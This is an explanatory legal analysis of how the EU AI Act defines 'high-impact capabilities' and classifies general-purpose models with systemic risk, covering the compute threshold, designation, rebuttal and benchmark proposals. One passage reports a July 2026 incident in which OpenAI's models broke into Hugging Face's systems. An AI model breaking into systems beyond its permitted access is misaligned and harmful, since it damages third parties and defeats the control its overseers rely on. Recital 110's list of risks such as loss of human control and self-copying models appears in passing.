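# "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk test

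## The definition and the two routes into the systemic-risk class

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, as the EU's diplomatic service explains in *Safer and more transparent AI*. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished products and services that people use, and the rules for each system depend largely on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and high-risk uses such as sorting job applications.

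A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, on which other companies build such products. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the definition in Article 3(63) has three main elements: the model displays "significant generality", it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can integrate it into a variety of downstream systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release.

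The Act places duties on the model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for free and open-source models. Under Article 55, providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. The open-source relief does not apply to them.

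These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, the Commission may ask for source code, model weights, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

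A good deal therefore hangs on which models belong to the stricter tier. The main entry condition is that a model has "high-impact capabilities".

### Article 3(64), phrase by phrase

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". This definition sets a relative standard and does not specify a task that a model must be able to perform or a harm that it must be able to cause. Each part of the phrase affects which models meet the standard.

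"Match or exceed" means that a tie is enough. If four companies have equally capable models at the frontier, all four models have high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the definition excludes a model slightly behind them, because it contains no margin. Article 3(64) also does not settle whether matching the leaders in one capability is enough or whether the comparison covers all capabilities. A model might equal them at writing software but trail them badly in chemistry.

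Because the definition compares a model with "recorded" capabilities, somebody must have tested the leading models and kept the results. The definition doesn't specify who should do this, which tests count or whether the results must be public. Article 51 goes a little further by calling for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). But any such record will be incomplete. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after its release, or once the businesses deploying it start using it.

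The Act does not specify how to measure which models are "the most advanced". The plural "models" suggests a leading group rather than a single model, but the Act provides no ranking and no size for the group. It also sets no date for the comparison, so the standard rises whenever a stronger model appears. Critics have called the definition circular because the models that set the standard are also the ones it is supposed to identify.

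Annex XIII, the Act's list of criteria for the Commission, refers to "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images or protein sequences. This wording implies a separate frontier for each modality, whereas Article 3(64) read alone seems to describe only one.

### How systemic risk rests on the definition

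Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and a risk has to satisfy three conditions to qualify:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
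- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

The first condition narrows the definition most. A harm that much weaker models could cause just as easily is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities, however serious it is. Any vagueness in Article 3(64) also affects Article 3(65), because systemic risk by definition requires high-impact capabilities.

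The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, indicate what the legislators had in mind. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but recitals cannot override the articles. Recital 110 lists possible systemic risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of human control, models that copy themselves or train other models, disinformation, and discrimination. According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capability and reach, and also depends on factors such as its autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and how easily users can remove its safeguards.

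Some items on that list fit the definition badly. Lowering the barriers to building a weapon plausibly requires a very capable model, but less capable models can produce discriminatory text, so a provider could argue that this risk is not specific to frontier models.

Recital 111 repeats the definition of high-impact capabilities almost word for word and includes the explanation that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Under the recital, a model should also count as presenting systemic risks if it has a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach". This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk and treats reach as only one way in which a risk already tied to high-impact capabilities can affect the market. If millions of people used a mediocre model, its popularity could be enough for systemic risk under the recital, but a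 strict reading of Article 3(65) would rule it out. The operative rule on classification is closer to the recital, since it lets the Commission classify a model on the basis of "capabilities or an impact".

### The two routes in Article 51

That rule is Article 51(1). It works as a short decision procedure:

1. Is the model a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63)? If it is not, the inquiry stops, however dangerous the model may be.
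2. Does it have high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools, indicators and benchmarks? If so, it belongs to the class under route (a). The law presumes such capabilities once training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps by which developers count the computation spent on training.
3. If route (a) does not apply, has the Commission decided that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in route (a)? Such a decision, called designation, is route (b).

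Either route is sufficient. Under route (a), a model enters the class because of its capabilities, without any prior decision, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Route (b) requires a Commission decision, made on the Commission's own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that supports enforcement. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 members and had only recently held its first meeting, so the alert system was barely operational when enforcement began.

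For designation the Commission has to take account of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full:

- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the training compute, which the Commission may also gauge from estimated cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the input and output modalities, including the state-of-the-art thresholds for each, and specific types of input and output such as biological sequences;
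- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its access to tools;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Only criterion (f) has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high market impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Reaching that threshold establishes only one of the seven criteria and does not automatically place the model in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

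The annex assigns no weights to the criteria and sets no minimum number that a model must meet, so the Commission has wide room for judgment. In a statement on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the Commission says that factors such as autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. A model of modest size could therefore enter the class because of what it can do when connected to other software.

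A provider that disagrees with the designation can ask the Commission to reassess the model under Article 52(5), but no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so a provider cannot simply repeat its original case. The Commission must take the request into account and "may decide" to reassess, which leaves the matter largely to its discretion. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

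Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 and its August 2026 announcement on enforcement don't name any designated model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, already treats some providers as being in the stricter tier. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. Those models may have entered the class without being designated, since route (a) requires no decision.

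### ESM3 and the limits of designation

No designation has been published, so a proposed case is the best way to see how route (b) might work. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's interface, which filters requests for safety.

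The argument for designation starts from the risk of a biological attack. Qureshi and colleagues divide such an attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they have no measurements to support them. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, but argue that easing several steps raises the chance of success even if no single step becomes trivial.

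The legal part of the argument is stronger. Route (b) exists for models that route (a) misses, so ESM3 isn't ruled out by its training compute of about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the presumption's threshold. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output, and published work presents ESM3 as a state-of-the-art model for protein design. If each modality has its own frontier, as criterion (d) implies, ESM3 could be at the frontier of its modality without matching any chatbot.

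All of this assumes that ESM3 passes the first step, but it may well not be a general-purpose AI model. The Act doesn't define "significant generality". Qureshi and colleagues find some support for ESM3's generality in Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on large amounts of data, should count as general. They argue that its generality lies in the range of protein tasks it can do with little retraining, but they consider it unclear whether tasks such as generating sequences, predicting structures and annotating functions count as the "wide range of distinct tasks" that Article 3(63) requires. Recital 99 weakens the case that ESM3 is general, because its examples of general models handle text, audio, images or video.

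The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of these obligations ("the Guidelines") support the same conclusion more firmly. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Guidelines justify the focus on language by the range of tasks it allows a model to perform, and they exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems. They are not binding, and the Commission accepts that a model can fail the indicative test and still be general-purpose, but to designate ESM3 it would have to depart from its own published reading.

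Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences does not resolve the difficulty. The annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, and the reference could be to a broad model that also handles protein data.

The compute figure is also doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which they say has 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens (units of data). The usual rough estimate, six times parameters times tokens, gives about 6.5 × 10^21, some 165 times less. For the 98-billion-parameter version it gives 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer to the published figure, so the figure probably belongs to that version. If so, the freely downloadable model, the one that worries them most, is below the Guidelines' 10^23 threshold and also fails their language criterion.

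Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated by the Act". They regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy, but would prefer the Commission to also revise the Guidelines, for instance by adding a test that recognises generality within a specialised field. They also consider adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods. Their most far-reaching proposal is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model under the Annex XIII criteria whether or not it is general-purpose. This would remove the first step of the procedure for such models and would need new legislation.

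## The 10^25 FLOP presumption and how a provider can contest it

A model usually enters the systemic-risk class through Article 51(2), which presumes that it has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). This threshold was unchanged from the adopted Act in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. Performing 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 Nvidia A100s, chips widely used for AI training in the early 2020s, running at full speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100 can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in that time.

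Because of the presumption, the AI Office does not have to work out which models are "the most advanced" before applying the law. A provider can contest the presumption, but the procedure favours the Commission.

### Why a law about capabilities counts arithmetic

Testing what a model can do requires a finished model, but developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they can estimate the compute before a run starts and know it before release. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that this made compute the best available trigger for regulatory attention. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle verify it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a threshold keeps the burden on well-funded developers. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early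 2025, training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

The presumption relies on a connection between training compute and capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, reproduces data on 231 language models showing that models with larger training runs are better at predicting the next piece of text. Better prediction tends to bring broader abilities. Compute also gives some indication of average performance across many tasks, but it is not a reliable guide to any single task. This is awkward for a law concerned with particular dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

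Outside verification of a provider's declared compute is still underdeveloped. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two independent compute counts from each provider and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Cloud companies hold records that could confirm the numbers, but the Commission might need new legislation or the companies' cooperation to access them.

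### Where the figure came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special tier for powerful models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", as they were then called (Kutterer 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead. Agence Europe reports that the negotiators settled the matter in the first 22 hours of the final talks, which began on 6 December 2023.

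The compromise text included the 10^25 figure by the next day. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a press report that models above 10^25 operations would automatically be classified as "systemic". Kutterer used a leaked proposal of the same date, in which benchmarks still to be defined could also trigger the presumption. The final Article 51(2) kept only the compute figure. From the start, the deal gave providers the right to contest the classification.

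The Commission explained the choice only loosely. At a press conference after the deal, it said that the criterion was meant to include important generative models and left companies to work out whether they were covered, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. Fortune (2023) reported that only OpenAI's GPT-4 would automatically qualify. In a statement the day after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) said the threshold was too high because it would cover only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of late 2023.

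### How to count to 10^25

There is no standard method for measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods, but providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent.

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers: how many chips the developer used, how many seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

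The parameter-based method, which the Commission calls "architecture-based", starts from the model itself. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token, the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Two models with published weights show what the formula does:

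- **Llama 3.1 405B**, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.
- **DeepSeek-V3**, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

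DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. Its compute should be calculated from the active parameters, since the aim is to count the operations that the hardware performs. The Commission's formula uses the total parameter count because it is for dense models. Entering 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and place DeepSeek-V3 well above the threshold.

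A 30 percent error would not move either result across 10^25 FLOP. Post-training, the training that follows the main run, would not have put DeepSeek over the threshold either. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, on post-training. That would bring the total to only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The word "cumulative" in Article 51(2) raises the question of what else belongs in the sum. European Commission pages reproduce Recital 111, under which the total includes activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

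| Providers should count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| All training that directly changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a parent model whose abilities the developer distils into this one |
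| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

A provider that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training compute because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent, the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, and developers fine-tune too often to keep measuring it. The first argument now looks dated, since the figure for R1 was 20 percent only a year later. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have anticipated this shift a year earlier.

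A provider's own later training adds to the same total, because the Commission treats everything from the start of the main pre-training run onwards as one model. Under the Guidelines' indicative test, however, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 presumption threshold. If the original was a systemic-risk model and the company can neither learn nor estimate its training compute, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the stricter duties for its modified version. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently this large.

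### Notice, rebuttal and decision

The two-week period for notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) starts when the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". Notice can therefore fall due before training ends, or even before it starts. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run and to notify it if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, they have to keep checking throughout the model's life. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

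Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross the threshold. The model does not exist yet, so there is little to assess. They therefore recommend further submissions after training and again once the model is final.

Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, however a model acquired them, but the Commission applies it more narrowly. Under its Guidelines, a provider currently has to notify only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it makes a large enough modification to a systemic-risk model. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that equalled the best in the world would meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a). Its provider would therefore owe the stricter duties but, on the Commission's reading, would not have to notify.

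A provider contests the classification by presenting its arguments with the notification. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. In principle, the European Commission accepts arguments either that the model does not match the most advanced models or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason.

When a provider's argument rests on its model's capabilities, the Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete. It strongly advises providers to include other relevant information, such as the model's size, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The burden is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers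 how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. All else being equal, a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has an easier case than one whose model used 3.8 × 10^25.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and neither does the Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026, which deals with model evaluations and fines. Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties, so delay hurts the provider more than the Commission. The duties apply from when the model met the condition, and if the Commission accepts the arguments, they end only when it informs the provider.

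Acceptance is also provisional. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider for the omission.

### Can a frontier model be free of systemic risk?

The harder legal question is whether a provider can contest classification by arguing that its model is safe, even though it matches the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for classification. They say the model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, including the market impact and the potential to spread. Otherwise, they point out, the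 strict tier would include every frontier model, even one whose nearly perfect guardrails prevent it from posing systemic risk.

The wording of Article 51(1) weighs against them. A model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets "any of the following conditions", and condition (a) mentions only high-impact capabilities. Likewise, under Recital 111, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities".

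Article 52(2) gives them better support. It allows a provider to show that its model does not present systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement in Article 51(1)(a) that the model have high-impact capabilities. The legislators therefore evidently thought that a model could meet the requirement without presenting systemic risk. The Commission accepts this too, saying that such models typically present systemic risks but that "there may be cases where this is not so".

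Together, the two articles suggest a position between the two readings, in which high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model into the class, but a provider can get it out by proving that it presents no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues propose making systemic risk a separate condition for entry, which would let a provider that sincerely believed its model was safe treat it as outside the class from the beginning. Under Article 52, the provider instead has to notify the Commission, make its case and comply in the meantime.

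Even on this middle reading, guardrails are a poor ground for an exemption. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics". A filter outside the model is hard to describe as a characteristic of the model, although refusal behaviour trained into the weights might qualify. The Commission rules out both. Under its Guidelines, mitigations that a provider has adopted or plans to adopt are not suitable grounds for exclusion, because the underlying risk remains and needs continuous attention.

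That seems right, because mitigation is itself one of the Article 55 duties. If good mitigation took a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have to maintain the safeguards that had justified the exemption, or report serious incidents when they failed. A provider would have a better case for exemption if its model matched the most advanced models only in fields where large-scale harm is implausible, assuming that such a model has high-impact capabilities at all. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

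### Where compute and capability come apart

The presumption depends on the link between training compute and capability, which has weakened since 2023. Erben and colleagues give several reasons, one of which is that reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, do additional computation while answering a question. This can improve the answers considerably, but it happens after training and so doesn't count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do, depending on how much computation each uses to answer.

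Synthetic data causes a related problem because a developer can use compute to produce better training data and then need less compute for the training itself. Under the Guidelines, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is private but not if it is public, since nobody could reliably tell public synthetic data from the rest of the internet. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs and acquires some of its abilities. The developer may have to count the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the much larger amount used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than its compute suggests, as can a model trained with more efficient algorithms.

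Heim and Koessler considered compute hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a weaker model. Erben and colleagues also list this as an advantage, but they warn that every rule about which compute counts gives developers a reason to design around it. The exclusion of parent models is an obvious example of a rule that developers might exploit.

Hacker and colleagues raise a different objection to the proxy. They argue that even a perfect measure of capability would miss smaller systems built deeply into critical infrastructure, while catching models that took enormous compute to train but that hardly anyone relies on.

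Defenders of the threshold can accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler describe compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and recommend it only as an "initial filter". Regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, and closer evaluation should then determine what safeguards a model needs. Capability tests and risk estimates would be more accurate, but they are harder to carry out and come too late for a first screening.

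The Act follows this design only in part. Crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers all the Article 55 duties as well as the duty to notify, although the safeguards a provider needs still depend on its own risk assessment. A filter also needs a way to correct mistakes. If the threshold wrongly captures a model, the provider can rebut the presumption under Article 52(2), but it bears the burden and the duties apply in the meantime. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that the threshold misses, but may have to find it without any notice from the provider.

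## Measuring a model against "the most advanced models"

A provider that contests the compute presumption will usually argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission has to make a similar comparison when it designates a model based on its capabilities. This comparison is the only test in Article 3(64), which doesn't define which models count as "most advanced".

This is why the definition is called circular. Suppose everyone agreed on a ranking of all models from strongest to weakest. If the top three are "the most advanced", those three have high-impact capabilities, because each matches or exceeds the weakest member of the group. The same reasoning works for the top ten or any other cutoff, so the definition doesn't help anyone choose one. The European Commission comes close to conceding this in its Guidelines, which treat having high-impact capabilities as equivalent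 to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'".

The definition is circular but not contradictory, because anyone who can identify the leading models by some other means can apply it. However, the Act leaves those means to benchmarks and indicators that the Commission may specify. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* similarly criticizes the Act for treating "systemic risk", a contested term, as if its meaning were settled.

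### What the definition leaves open

The size of the group makes a large difference. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. Among models released by the end of July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. If only the leader counts as most advanced, one model had high-impact capabilities. Including models within two points of the leader adds three more, and including those within five points brings the total to eight. All eight come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so even the five-point margin excludes every Google model. The scores also don't establish for certain which of the top four is best, since the 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

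The Commission judges a model at the time of notification, which may be before training starts. A provider may therefore have to compare forecasts for an unbuilt model with existing models, and the most advanced models may have changed by the time its own launches. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

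It is also unclear which capabilities count when no model leads on all of them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the JRC, reports test results from early 2025 in which OpenAI's o1-preview was best at general knowledge and science, and its o3-mini was best at mathematics and programming. If leading in one field is enough, a specialised model could qualify, which would support Qureshi and colleagues' case for designating the protein model ESM3. If overall ability matters instead, someone has to decide how much each capability counts.

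An overall score can also hide weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the ECI on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Neither met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

Finally, developers use some models internally without releasing them. The research and prototyping exception in Article 3(63) keeps some of these out of the comparison because they do not count as general-purpose AI models. But the exception does not clearly cover a model that a company uses for its ordinary work.

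*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. The article starts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role.

If the Act covers unreleased models, a literal reading of Article 3(64) would include them in the comparison. The standard would then depend on capabilities that only their developers can see, and a company could weaken the case for classifying its public models by keeping a better one in-house. These are good reasons to limit the comparison to released models, whatever duties apply to unreleased ones.

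### Models that fall behind

Hacker and colleagues object that the definition creates a "moving target problem". As stronger models appear, a former frontier model can lose its classification even though its risks and uses haven't changed. When progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. They contrast this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose strictest tier starts at 45 million monthly users in the Union, so a platform does not leave that tier because a larger one appears.

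The standard is supposed to move. The Commission says it has no fixed level in mind and expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". A list of dangerous capabilities written in 2023 would have had to anticipate abilities that no model yet had. A relative test applies the heaviest duties to models with the newest capabilities, whose risks people understand least.

There is also a case for letting older models drop out of the systemic-risk category, because a weaker model adds less to what an attacker can do once anyone can use a stronger one. This holds only if the stronger model is as easy to misuse. The older model may be more dangerous if people can download it freely and remove its safeguards, while the stronger model's provider guards it closely.

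The Guidelines do not explain how a model leaves the systemic-risk class once more advanced models have overtaken it, which is a practical problem for many models. Providers can request a reassessment after six months only for designated models, and the Guidelines set out no procedure for overtaken models that entered through the compute presumption.

The training compute of a model above 10^25 FLOP does not shrink, so the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities continues to apply. The provider could argue that Article 51(1)(a) covers only a model that "has" such capabilities now, but it would risk a fine if it stopped complying on that basis. The changing standard set by the most advanced models is therefore mainly a problem for designated models and for models below 10^25 FLOP that qualify on their capabilities alone.

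### Three readings of "specific to"

Hacker and colleagues also argue that less advanced models can cause systemic harm. Their examples include image models well behind the frontier that produce fake nude pictures of real people, and ageing AI in banks that fails repeatedly. Whether the Act can treat such harm as systemic depends on Article 3(65), under which a systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. They distinguish three readings:

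- **A kind of risk found only in the most advanced models.** Older models can already help with cyberattacks, disinformation or bioterrorism to some extent, so this reading could exclude many of the risks that the Act is supposed to cover.
- **A level of risk that is significantly higher in the most advanced models.** Help with biological weapons would qualify if a frontier model gave an attacker much more assistance than an older model. A risk that is high but roughly equal in both would not.
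- **A risk arising from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them.** These abilities could include writing text and generating images, so large-scale discrimination and false information could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad reading based on shared abilities, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is a matter of degree, and Recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Article 51 also links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify.

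This is the most convincing reading of the text, but it adds a second comparison that changes over time. If older or cheaper models become nearly as helpful to an attacker as the frontier models, the risk may stop being "specific" to the frontier just as it becomes more widespread.

Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk separately from deciding which models the Article 55 duties cover. The law could define the risk by its severity and spread, then limit the duties through explicit thresholds for compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. It could exclude smaller models to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement, without implying that those models are harmless. The law would still have to set a number for any benchmark threshold.

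### The JRC study's benchmark score

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to calculate one. They are outside experts, and their study does not represent the Commission's position. They leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

The method starts with six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics problem set, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test models as agents on software engineering and machine learning. The study would use only part of each of these last two benchmarks to save money.

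A benchmark belongs in the basket if it is widely accepted, public and reasonably cheap to run, and if it adds to the coverage of general capabilities. It must also not be "saturated", which the study defines as the three best models all scoring within one percentage point of the maximum.

The worked example uses only MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, with results for 33 models. A score of 80 percent may be ordinary on one test and outstanding on another, so the method first standardises the scores. For each benchmark, it subtracts the models' average score and divides by a measure of how much their scores vary.

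The next step is to find the first principal component. With four benchmarks, each model is a point in four-dimensional space, and the first principal component is the direction along which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this direction runs roughly from generally weak models to generally strong ones. A model's position along it is its overall score. In the example, this component accounts for 69 percent of the variation between models. Much of the rest reflects differences in what each model is good at, which the score leaves out.

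The result is a formula into which anyone can enter a model's benchmark results, written as fractions between 0 and 1. It multiplies each result by a fixed weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the products are:

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
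| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

They add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. After standardisation each benchmark counts for about a quarter of the total, so the elaborate method makes little difference here. A plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version like this as an alternative that more people could understand.

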